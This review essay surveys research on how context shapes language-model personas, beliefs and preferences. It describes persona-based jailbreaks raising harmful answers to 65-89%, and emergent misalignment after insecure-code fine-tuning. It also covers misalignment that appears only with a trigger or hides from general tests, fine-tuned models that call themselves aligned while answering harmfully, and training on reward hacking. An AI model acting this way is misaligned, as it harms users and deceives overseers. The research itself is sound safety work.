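*The Assistant Axis* reports experiments on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B that provide evidence on how context changes a model's persona and how the persona then affects its behaviour.

The researchers chose 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each with the help of another language model. Under each prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. A language model judge removed the responses that didn't express the role. The researchers then averaged the activations at a middle layer of the network over the remaining responses to get a vector for each role. They made separate vectors for responses that fully adopted the role and responses in which the model still identified as an AI.

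Next, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Between 4 and 19 components were enough to explain 70% of the variation among roles. This supports the claim that personas can compress behaviour, since a few numbers describe most of how hundreds of characters differ. However, the same components explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations in ordinary chat responses. Much of the rest probably reflects the responses' topics and sentence structure.

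The first component ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. It ordered the roles almost identically in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 for every pair of models. The default Assistant lay near the consultant end. The second component was similar in Qwen and Llama but less so in Gemma, and Gemma's third component had almost nothing in common with that of the other two models. Only the first component therefore looks like a candidate for a universal dimension of persona.

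To measure it directly, the researchers subtracted the average of the role vectors from the default Assistant's average activations, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Steering the base versions of Gemma and Llama towards the Assistant end made them write more often as therapists and consultants and less often about spiritual purposes. Post-training seems to have built the Assistant partly from helpful human characters that the model had already learned.

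The researchers tested how context moves a model along this axis by having other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed near the Assistant while helping with code or writing, but drifted away in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Emotional disclosures and demands that the models reflect on their own nature caused drift, while requests for checklists and technical explanations kept them near the Assistant.

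The researchers could predict much of this from the latest user message. A linear formula, applied to a list of numbers representing the message's meaning, explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response lay on the axis. This formula is a rule for predicting the persona from measurable features of the context, which an indexed theory lacks. The messages all came from the same four kinds of conversation, though, so predicting responses in a new kind would be a harder test.

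The link from persona to behaviour is weaker. The researchers gave a model one of 2,750 openings, each made up of a role and an unrelated question, and recorded its position on the axis. They then asked it one of 440 harmful questions. The position correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it explained about 15% to 27% of the variation. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often, so we also need to know which character the model has moved towards.

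Changing the persona still has a large effect on behaviour. The three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of harmful questions when they received only the question, but to between 65% and 89% when the prompt also assigned a character likely to comply. Steering the models towards the Assistant considerably reduced harmful answers to the prompts with a character. Steering them away from the Assistant made them adopt roles more completely. When assigned the role of a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own name when asked, but after being steered away it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman identities, so the same intervention led to different characters in different models.

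Finally, the researchers tried a form of steering that acts only when a model strays too far:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

h stands for the activations, v for the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ for the current position along it and τ for the lowest position allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the position is 2, the formula adds 3 units to bring it up to 5. If the position is 7, the formula changes nothing. Applying the formula at several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful responses to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability. The axis is therefore a cause of the behaviour as well as a correlate, although about 40% of the harmful responses remained.

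### When training on code changes everything else

The most studied test of the persona account is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to write code with security holes. The models then expressed hostile wishes, such as harming humans, in conversations unrelated to code. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Costa and Vicente repeated the experiment with four models and added a control group trained on secure code. They had GPT-4o score the answers to eight open questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

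| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93 | 82 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 89 | 84 | 54 |

On the persona account, someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is probably malicious or sarcastic, so the training strengthens those traits in the Assistant, which then shows them in other contexts too. The account also explains why a small change to the training prompts can prevent this spread. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, writing it shows only that the Assistant follows instructions.

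Later work suggests that this remedy is less complete than it seemed. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment by Dubiński and colleagues in which such prompts hid the misalignment from general tests, but it still appeared on prompts that resembled the training data. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that a model that learns to write insecure code only after a trigger is misaligned only when the trigger is present. The harmful character can therefore be tied to a context, so we can't predict when it will appear just from knowing that the model has learned it.

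*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that the training draws on characters from pre-training. The study used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that are often easier to interpret. In four open-weight models, misaligned training strengthened features related to deception and manipulation. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could also bring misaligned models close to their original behaviour. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found stories about villains and domination.

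Costa and Vicente tested whether fine-tuned models can still play other characters as well as before, as they should if fine-tuning only turns the Assistant into a villain. They had each model answer 30 questions about moral values ten times in the role of each of 100 personas. For GPT-4o, the share of answers at the extremes of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% after training on secure code.

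The personas also became less consistent. Averaged over the four models, a measure of how repeatable their answers were fell by 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, so the spread of repeated answers grew roughly fourfold and two-and-a-half-fold. Much of the damage therefore comes from fine-tuning of any kind, though insecure code did more. The models showed no detectable loss on a test of general knowledge. A theory with constants for each persona would need new constants after such training, even for personas that the training never mentioned.

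Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested whether the new Assistant is a consistent character. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets, then showed each version descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled. The versions trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports chose the misaligned AI in 96% to 100% of trials. The versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice always chose the aligned one. But over ten runs of each test question, these last three gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

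A malicious character might lie about being aligned, so the persona account can fit both patterns. But nobody used it to predict which datasets would produce which pattern, and bad medical advice is no more openly malicious than bad legal advice. Weckauff and colleagues point out that the account doesn't specify how coherent a new persona will be. They suggest that training may strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without strengthening those behind self-description. As preliminary evidence, they found that the two sets of traits correspond to nearly perpendicular directions in the model's activations. If traits that occur together in people can occur separately in a model, knowing that it has one tells us less about whether it has the others.

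*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) proposes an explanation without personas. It measures how far a test prompt lies from the centre of the harmful training data in the model's representations before fine-tuning. Prompts closer to the training data produced more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This is a context-variable law, because researchers can measure the distance before they see any misbehaviour. It also fits cases in which the harmful character appears only on prompts like those in training, whereas an evil persona that had taken over completely would be harmful at any distance.

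The distance predicts where misbehaviour will appear but not what form it will take. The persona account explains why training on insecure code would make a model hostile to humans rather than just careless in its advice, which distance alone cannot explain. The two could be parts of one theory, in which distance helps determine how strongly a context brings out the new persona.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tests a similar idea by intervention. The researchers first trained a model to respond under an unusual prompt, such as one for a playful mentor, as it would under its default prompt. They then used the unusual prompt to teach it a new behaviour, such as reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Without the first step, much of the new behaviour stayed tied to that prompt. Their measure of how closely it was tied was 18.5 points for the mentor and 34.6 for a persona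 called Competitor. With the first step, these scores fell to −0.1 and 2.0, and scores fell in all nine conditions tested.

They had predicted this from the idea that training spreads more widely when the persona is closer to the default. The result is impressive, but it doesn't show that personas are the cause. The first step teaches the model to treat two prompts alike, so almost any theory in which learning carries over between similar contexts would predict it too.

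### How a stable trait can produce variable behaviour

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel pointed out that scores on personality questionnaires typically correlated at only about 0.2 to 0.3 with behaviour measured in other ways. At a correlation of 0.3, the scores account for 9% of the variation in behaviour. Mischel doubted that broad traits could predict what someone would do in a given situation. If he was right about people, there is less reason to expect that a model's persona will predict its answers.

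William Fleeson replied in a 2001 article by treating a trait as a stable distribution of changing states. An extravert is sometimes quiet and an introvert sometimes talkative, but the extravert is talkative more often. Harry and Feng (2026) recount in *Personas Are Not People* that psychologists found most trait-related variation in behaviour occurs within a person from one moment to the next, and that treating traits as distributions helped to resolve the debate.

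An example with invented numbers shows how both sides could be right. Suppose people's average talkativeness has a variance of 1, and each person's talkativeness varies around their own average with a variance of 3. The correlation between two occasions is then 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, about as low as Mischel's figures. The correlation between the average of 30 independent occasions and the average of another 30 is 1/(1 + 3/30) = 0.91. The trait therefore predicts a person's average talkativeness over a month much better than their talkativeness on a particular evening.

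Mischel later proposed, with Yuichi Shoda, that this variation has a stable structure, and in 1995 they described personality as a set of if–then patterns. Suppose Ana argues back in 80% of disagreements with her boss and 20% of those with colleagues, while Ben does the reverse. If each of them disagrees with their boss as often as with colleagues, both argue back half the time, and a questionnaire about argumentativeness might give them the same score. Their average is of very little use for predicting what either will do tomorrow, but if the four percentages are the same next year, someone who knows them can predict both people's behaviour well.

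This would save the weaker persona view, but the theory would need many more constants. If personas and situations have separate effects that add on some scale, describing one behaviour for 275 roles in five situations takes 279 constants. If each role has its own if–then pattern, it takes 1,375, and the theory is tied to contexts as well as personas.

### One persona in several situations

Harry and Feng cite *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026), which tests whether a persona prompt has the same effect in different situations. Han, Kwon and Gratch gave language models prompts that set one of five personality traits high or low, such as "You are a highly extroverted person". Each model then talked to a second agent that had no personality prompt in four settings: a casual chat, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire,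 and a conversation with someone in distress.

The prompts affected word choice in much the same way in all four settings. Agents prompted to be highly agreeable used words for positive emotions at more than twice the rate of those given the opposite prompt, and each group's rate was almost the same in every setting. How often the agents reached agreement varied much more. Across all the personality prompts, they agreed with their partner in 65% of the decisions about art but in only about 7% of the disputes. Setting a trait high instead of low changed the agreement rate by an average of 34 percentage points in the art decisions and about 10 in the disputes.

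Some traits had opposite effects in different situations. Agents prompted to be high in neuroticism agreed in 90% of the decisions about art and none of the disputes, compared with 30% and 10% for agents prompted to be low in it. This looks like an if–then pattern, but all the rates are multiples of ten, so each probably rests on about ten conversations, and the difference in the disputes may be a single conversation.

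Han and colleagues interpret the changes as adaptation to the setting, similar to how people adapt, rather than as inconsistency. This interpretation is more than a new label only if the same persona would show the same pattern in repeat experiments with other disputes and other shared decisions. The setting also limits what any persona can achieve, since two agents who want incompatible things will often fail to agree, however friendly they are.

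Harry and Feng found almost the opposite in Claude Haiku 4.5. They compared it with 1,667 Reddit users, using three posts from each user, all in different forums. After correcting for the small number of posts, they found that stable differences between people explained only about 1% of the variation in the personality traits expressed in the real posts. The share was 91% when Claude Haiku 4.5 played the same people from fixed descriptions, and still 80% when the prompt also mentioned the context.

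This is a serious failure for anyone who wants to simulate people, and Harry and Feng argue that more detailed descriptions can't fully correct it. It is more encouraging for a theory of the language model, because knowing the persona would be enough to predict most of the variation. What a persona predicts may depend on the kind of behaviour. In this experiment the model only had to give ratings in character, while the agents in the refund dispute had to deal with an opponent.

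In a second experiment by Harry and Feng, the model rated advertisements for a clinical trial while playing people who trusted the healthcare system, distrusted it or were neutral. Whichever advertisement it saw, its appeal ratings stayed close to 4 for trusting people, 2 for distrustful people and 3 for neutral people. Harry and Feng also tested a finer pattern, how the effect of trust differed between advertisements, by comparing six of these differences with a survey of 829 Black adults in the United States. The model matched the direction of five differences, but it matched none after they added one sentence about the advertisement's theme to the prompt.

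The average effect of the persona was therefore easy to predict, but a single sentence changed its if–then pattern. The differences in this pattern were probably small, since the ratings hardly depended on the advertisement, and small differences change sign easily. But the weaker persona view requires stable if–then patterns, and nobody has yet shown that a model has them.

### Are assistants becoming less coherent?

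In April 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist wrote in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* that assistants' personas seemed to be getting less coherent, even as the models became more capable. Older chat models seemed strikingly "mode-collapsed" by comparison, meaning that their outputs were all much alike. If this is right, the persona account fits new assistants less well than old ones.

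Marks and colleagues have the opposite impression. They say the persona selection model did not seem to become a worse guide to assistants' behaviour during 2025, although they think it could. Both sides are reporting impressions from experience, and they may mean different things by "persona". An assistant that sounds the same everywhere is easy to recognise as one character, but a character can also be coherent while treating people differently, as Ana does with her boss and her colleagues.

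To find out whether an assistant's varied behaviour is like Ana's, researchers could measure, for example, how often it disagrees with users in twenty kinds of situation, then repeat the measurements with new examples of each kind and correlate the two sets of rates. A correlation near 1 would mean that the assistant has a stable character whose behaviour varies with the situation. If the correlation were near 0 even with many samples from each example, knowing the kind of situation would not help predict how often the assistant disagrees, and its persona would predict only an average.

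## Whether preferences and beliefs predict behaviour in new settings

If a language model has stable preferences or beliefs, researchers should be able to infer them from some of its responses and use them to predict its responses in a different setting. Successful predictions would make a theory of the model itself possible. If the predictions fail, the inferred quantities only summarise one kind of response, as defenders of context-indexed theories expect. Mazeika and colleagues' utilities had predicted only new answers to the same kind of question. In 2026, researchers extended the test to new instructions, new subjects and new kinds of task, and beliefs have so far predicted behaviour better than preferences have.

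### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number per case could account for a model's answers to many different questions about that case. They interpret the number as the model's degree of belief, but leave open whether models really believe anything. They used 500 cases from each of three domains:

- in medicine, whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given a profile from a US health survey;
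- in Werewolf, a game in which players try to find out who among them is secretly a werewolf, whether a certain player is one;
- in social science, whether people in one condition of an experiment scored higher on average than people in the other.

The model answered 16 prompts about each case. In three, it estimated how likely the event was, as a number, on a verbal scale or as a range. In the other 13, it made a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these 13 gave no decision rule, and the other 12 presented four rules in three framings each. For example, one prompt had the model screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another stated that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one, and a third offered a bet that gained four points if the patient was ill and lost one point otherwise. Anyone who maximises expected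 value should act at the same 20% threshold in all three.

Smolin and Wilder assume that the answers are related to the belief z in a simple way. For a decision prompt j,

log-odds of acting = α_j + β_j × logit(z),

where logit(z) is the log-odds of the belief. The constant α_j measures how inclined the model is to act on this prompt, and β_j measures how much its belief matters. The model acts half the time when logit(z) equals −α_j/β_j, which is its decision threshold. If α_j is 2.8 and β_j is 2, the threshold is −1.4 in log-odds, or about 20%.

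They require β_j to be positive, so a model that assigns the disease a higher probability is more likely to screen for it. Without some such restriction, one number could encode any set of 16 answers, and the theory would rule out nothing. They also assume that the probability a model states equals z on average, which fixes the scale.

They estimated the constants on some of the cases. For each remaining case, they inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and predicted the 13 decisions, or did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases with different responses that the formula ranks correctly. Guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable of the nine models, the formula scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and explained 60% to 90% of the variance in their responses. It did much worse for less capable models. Giving each case two numbers instead of one,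 or allowing more flexible curves, made almost no difference.

### New instructions and new subjects

These predictions still relied on constants estimated separately for every prompt. Smolin and Wilder then tried a version that a researcher can apply to a prompt that nobody has tested:

log-odds of acting = α + β × (logit(z) − logit(τ))

Here τ is the threshold that the instruction states or implies, and α and β are the same for every instruction. If α is 0, the model acts half the time when its belief is exactly at the threshold. The larger β is, the more abruptly the model switches from one decision to the other. The table shows what the formula predicts for a model that estimates a patient's chance of kidney disease at 25%, with α = 0 and two invented values of β.

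| Threshold in the instruction | Equivalent bet (gain against loss) | Chance of screening, β = 1 | Chance of screening, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 to 1 | 86% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 75% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 4 to 1 | 57% | 81% |
| 33.3% | 2 to 1 | 40% | 12% |

Smolin and Wilder fitted α and β on two framings and predicted decisions in the third, then did the same with the three domains, and finally held out a framing and a domain together. For the most capable models, concordance was close to 1 and pooled R², the share of variance explained, was about 0.6 to 0.8. For weaker models, the predictions were considerably less accurate than when α and β were fitted separately for each prompt.

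For the capable models, this is a context-variable law that passes a held-out test. The prompt supplies the input τ, and the same two constants for each model apply across medicine, a party game and social science. Part of the law can be calculated in advance, because a model that follows its instructions should have a threshold equal to τ. GPT-5.6 Terra's threshold was close to τ in every framing. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, had different thresholds for equivalent instructions. Weaker models also often needed more conviction to accept a bet than to follow a stated threshold.

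The law connects a model's answers to one another, but it doesn't predict the belief from the patient's profile. To predict a decision about a new patient, someone must first ask the model something else about that patient. Few questions are needed for the best models, because a single stated probability provided over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that all the other answers together provided. The law also covers only yes-or-no unknowns and single decisions, so it doesn't predict how a model will choose among five diagnoses or carry out a task with many steps.

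All 16 prompts included an instruction to reason before answering, so a capable model could write down an estimate and compare it with the stated threshold. The law might therefore describe how well models carry out a procedure given in the prompt, much as the models that wrote out their counts did well on coin tosses. However, capable models also came closer than weak ones to acting on a threshold when the prompt gave no rule.

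Reasoning also affects the belief itself. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. For a typical case, about half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. A model may therefore arrive at a probability of 15% in one run and 30% in another, and act sensibly on each. So the law combines constants that are properties of the model with a belief that depends partly on the text the model has just written.

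### Preferred outcomes as incentives

A person who strongly prefers one charity to another might work harder in a competition if the prize goes to the charity they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do the same. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, using the same kind of utility model as Mazeika and colleagues. The outcomes were political policies and lives saved among followers of different religions, people of different nationalities and different animal species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome.

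Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Zhou and Ackerman paired entries written for an outcome in the top third of the model's own ranking with entries written for one in the bottom third, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. Three language models judged each of the 8,400 pairs in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes.

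They also tried other changes to the prompt, to check that the tasks and judges could detect a difference in effort. The last column shows in how many of the 28 combinations of model and task the first version was clearly better.

| First version of the prompt | Second version | Comparisons won by the first | Clear wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises an outcome the model ranks high | Promises one it ranks low | 51.2% | 0 |
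| Urges the model to do its best | Doesn't | 76.8% | 25 |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 |
| Promises a harmful outcome | Promises nothing | 40.5% | Not applicable |

The 95% interval for the first result runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small effect is possible, but it would be far smaller than that of a simple appeal. Larger gaps in utility didn't lead to larger differences in quality. Nor did the models write better for a high-ranked outcome than for the generic good cause used in the test of appeals, even though the appeal showed they could do better. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't change the result.

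The models evidently processed the promise, since they wrote worse for harmful outcomes. This finding also suggests a gap in the main test. In three of the four groups, every outcome was a number of lives saved, so even the low-ranked option was usually good. A model might write equally well for two good outcomes but worse for a bad one. Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful causes because developers had probably trained models against them, and did not take them from each model's ranking. Placing the harmful causes on the same utility scale as the other outcomes would show whether utility predicts the drop in writing quality.

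A defender of stable preferences can reply that a good assistant should translate equally well whichever cause benefits, and that its preferences would appear when it has to evaluate something. Zhou and Ackerman cite an experiment by Slama and colleagues that fits this reply. Models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. The reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim, because utilities that predict advice but not task performance can support a theory of the model only if the theory states beforehand where they apply.

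### Choosing a task and then doing it

The choices in these experiments have no consequences for the model, which never receives the kayak or sees the pandas saved. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead gave 20 models pairs of tasks and made them start on the one they chose. The tasks included questions like those on the website Quora and professional assignments from 44 occupations. In a third experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 words or 40.

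The models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, like sorting, than for creative tasks with the same length of output, like writing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. On the chess-style rating scale that Wang and colleagues used, this feature lowered a question's rating by 310 points, so a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time.

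One result comes close to a prediction across settings. Wang and colleagues first let the models write freely, then used a language model to compose questions that would elicit similar texts. When the models chose between these questions and real ones from Quora, nearly every model preferred the composed questions to every other category. What models write freely therefore predicts what they choose between two options. However, the models also preferred well-written questions, and the composed questions are probably better written than the average question on Quora. A fairer comparison would have the same language model rewrite the real questions first.

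Similar free writing did not predict similar free use of tools. The models wrote similar essays when they could choose any subject, and 84% of the 400 essays were labelled "contemplative". But when they had free time with a web browser and a command line, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read news about astronomy.

Preferences were also less similar across models for professional assignments than for questions. The median rank correlation between two models' ratings of question types was 0.79, compared with roughly 0.5 to 0.6 for industries, and a few pairs of models had correlations near zero. A law of preferences with the same constants in every model is therefore more plausible for questions than for professional assignments.

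Making models do the tasks removes one objection to earlier experiments, but all the choices still came from one kind of prompt with two options. The study also does not show whether a model does better work on the task it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman found no such link for preferred outcomes.

### The reasons models give

Asking a model what it cares about would be much easier than inferring it from thousands of choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) compared the two methods. They gave models pairs of invented options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better on at least one attribute, so the model had to make a trade-off. It chose an option and said which attribute had mattered most.

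Freedman and Toni used 400 problems to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute. They coded the levels as −1, 0 and 1, and assumed that

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄,

where each d is A's level minus B's level on one attribute. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1.2 for safety, 0.5 for durability and 0.4 for adherence, and β₀ is 0. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and durability but two levels worse on safety, the sum is 1.5 + 0.5 − 2.4 = −0.4, so the model chooses A about 40% of the time. The formula predicts B, and safety is the attribute that contributes most to that prediction.

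On 100 new problems, such formulas predicted 80.4% of choices, averaged over three subjects and four models, each with and without extended reasoning. Even the best possible rule that makes a single prediction per problem couldn't exceed about 84%, because the models' answers to the same problem varied. When Freedman and Toni gave a model the same problem 12 times, with the options and attributes in different orders, two of its answers agreed only 73.3% of the time on average.

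The attribute that a model named matched the one inferred from its choices only 61.0% of the time. Many of the mismatches occurred when the two leading attributes contributed almost equally to the choice. For models' own reports, the disagreement rate was 42.0% in the quarter of cases where these contributions were closest and 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. Freedman and Toni also removed one attribute from the prompt in 314 cases where the two methods disagreed. Removing the attribute inferred from behaviour changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. The inferred weights were therefore better evidence of what influenced the choice.

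Together with the results on probabilities, this suggests that a capable model's stated probability that a patient is ill is a good guide to its decisions, but that a model's explanation of why it made a decision is less reliable. The two experiments used different models and problems, though, and nobody has yet compared both kinds of report on the same decisions.

Freedman and Toni's weights passed an easier test than Smolin and Wilder's constants did. Freedman and Toni fitted new weights for drugs, public policies and software, and tested each set on held-out problems from the same subject. Their theory needs separate weights for each subject, and it doesn't supply the weights for choosing a hospital or a car.

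### Capability and consistency

Mazeika and colleagues found fewer cyclic preferences in larger models. Wang and colleagues found the same trend for tasks that models had to perform, and Smolin and Wilder found that more capable models respond more consistently to equivalent instructions. But of the five models in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, the most capable (Claude Sonnet 4.6) was the most sensitive to deployment context, and the least capable (Llama 3.1 8B) was the least sensitive.

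The evidence that more capable models make more coherent choices is mixed. On the Quora-style questions, the correlation between capability and the logarithm of the rate of cycles was −0.67. Excluding models that strongly favoured one position, A or B, weakened it to −0.60, and the corresponding rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For the professional assignments, the correlation without such models was only −0.25. However, Wang and colleagues argue that a model with cyclic choices is incoherent whatever the cause, and Mazeika and colleagues still found the trend after averaging out the effect of position. Among the models Zhou and Ackerman tested, the accuracy with which utilities predicted held-out choices hardly rose with capability. It was 93.6% for Qwen3.5 9B and 95.6% for the much more capable Qwen3.6 Plus.

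Even if coherence does rise with capability, the results need not conflict, because the studies measure different things. Cycles show whether a model's answers are consistent within one context. A model could always rank three countries in one order when writing news and in the reverse order when writing a vlog. It would have no cycles in either context but would still be extremely sensitive to context. This is enough to reconcile the studies of preferences, but it doesn't fully explain the results of Smolin and Wilder, who compared answers across framings and found that capable models were more stable.

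Noise could also hide real shifts in weak models. A statistical test detects a shift more easily when a model's answers vary little, so counting significant differences makes models that answer at random look better. For example, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models what a person with certain tastes would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In some prompts they asked for the highest price the person would pay for one item, and in others they asked how much a price would have to change to make the person indifferent between two offers. If the answers are consistent, one dollar value per item should reproduce the average answers to both kinds of question.

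None of the six models passed. Five, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, failed in all nine groups of questions, while Qwen 3.6 27B failed in only four. But Qwen's answers were further from a consistent set of values than Claude's in all three domains. For hotels, the average error was 45% of the price for Qwen and 20% for Claude. Qwen probably failed fewer tests because its answers varied more, although some of that random variation also adds to its measured error.

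These are judgements about someone else's tastes, so they don't show that the models' own preferences are inconsistent. But they qualify the good results for beliefs, because strong models can give systematically different answers to two kinds of question whose answers should agree. For flights and apartments, the errors were only 2% to 6% of the price, and a single set of values would still predict most answers well.

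The results in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* show a similar contrast between the number of significant differences and their size. The first two numeric columns give the number of context comparisons in which a model's choices between countries differed significantly. The last two show how an outcome's rank changed between contexts in the utilities experiment.

| Model | Subjective traits, such as vibes | Democracy and life expectancy | Average change in rank (of 50) | Rank changes that were significant |
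|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 40 | 5 of 20 | 2.7 places | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 of 40 | 5 of 20 | 1.5 places | 17% |
| Qwen3 30B | 20 of 40 | 1 of 20 | 3.0 places | 29% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 14 of 40 | 6 of 20 | 2.9 places | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 of 40 | 14 of 20 | 2.6 places | 33% |

Outcomes changed rank by about the same amount in Llama 3.1 8B as in Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the changes were almost three times as likely to be significant in Claude. We would expect this if noise hides shifts in Llama, the weaker model. But noise also changes ranks, because outcomes with nearly equal utilities can swap places by chance. The percentage of significant changes therefore probably understates Llama's sensitivity to context, while the average change in rank overstates it. Claude's exchange rates varied more, but this doesn't show which model is more sensitive either,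 because small denominators can exaggerate the variation.

The remaining explanation is that capable models are better at telling contexts apart. A model that doesn't notice the difference between a vlog and a school essay can't adapt to it. This would also account for Smolin and Wilder's results, in which capable models responded to changes in threshold, as they should, and ignored irrelevant changes in framing.

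But the country rankings don't fit this explanation well. Claude has more significant differences than the other models only because of democracy and life expectancy, where a different audience is no reason to give a different answer. On the subjective traits, Qwen3 30B had one more significant difference than Claude. Qwen changed many answers on matters of taste and almost none on matters of fact, which looks much more like adaptation to an audience. Claude may answer so consistently within each context that the test detects small shifts between countries with similar life expectancies. In that case, noise in the other models would again be part of the explanation.

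To separate these explanations, researchers could give the same choices to models from Llama 3.1 8B up to the most capable now available, and change the prompt in three ways. They could reword the question, name a new task that gives no reason to answer differently, or describe an audience whose tastes do give a reason. They should measure the size of each shift in log-odds and subtract the shift that appears when they repeat the original prompt unchanged. Using choices on which each model is almost undecided would make shifts about equally easy to detect in all of them.

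If noise explains the difference between weak and capable models, the corrected shifts should be about the same size in both. If capable models tell contexts apart better, they should shift more than weak models when the audience gives them a reason to, and no more than weak models otherwise. Counting cycles in the same data would show whether coherence within a context and stability between contexts are separate properties. The two are separate if some models have almost no cycles in any context but still shift a great deal when only the task changes.

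The experiment would need 22,500 answers per model, less than a fifth of the number in the country experiment. That total includes the repeat of the original prompt and allows 90 answers to each choice in each version of the prompt. The standard error of a single shift would then be about 0.3 in log-odds, and averaging over 50 choices would reduce it to about 0.04.

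## Whether explanations of a model's internals generalise better than behavioural findings

Behavioural experiments can show that a model answers differently in a vlog and a school essay, but several causes could produce the same difference. Interpretability researchers look for the cause inside the model, in features (patterns of activation) and circuits (connected components that compute some features from others). A model has the same weights in every context, so researchers hope these explanations will hold in contexts where behavioural findings don't.

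So far, internal explanations, like behavioural findings, have often failed in new contexts, sometimes after changes that barely affected the model's accuracy. But in one fairly direct comparison, the best of them predicted mistakes on altered prompts better than the model's own confidence did.

### Two research programmes

The argument for studying a model's internals is that many rules can fit the same answers. Suppose a model solves 500 addition problems correctly. It may have learned to add, or it may have memorised these sums, and we can't tell which from its answers. If researchers find a circuit in the model that adds, they have a reason to expect correct answers to new problems. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) describe a common assumption that a model succeeds on new cases if and only if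 it has a mechanism that implements a correct algorithm.

In *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should study behaviour in its setting. They focus mainly on agents, which act over many steps and respond to what happens. In one experiment they cite, agents in a virtual village organised a Valentine's Day party. In others, agents deceived each other and formed alliances in games like Werewolf. These behaviours developed through interaction, without anyone programming them. Zhang, Feng and colleagues compare a model to a brain, which makes action possible but doesn't determine it. They add that the components responsible for a given behaviour become harder to find as models grow more complex.

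The comparison with a brain needs qualifying, because the weights determine the probability of every response given the full context, but not which contexts the model will meet. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the code that builds the model's prompts, calls tools and keeps track of the agent's state. If the agent sends an email, the reply becomes part of its next context, and nobody can work out that reply from the weights. Even a complete account of the circuits would therefore not be enough to predict what the agent does over a week.

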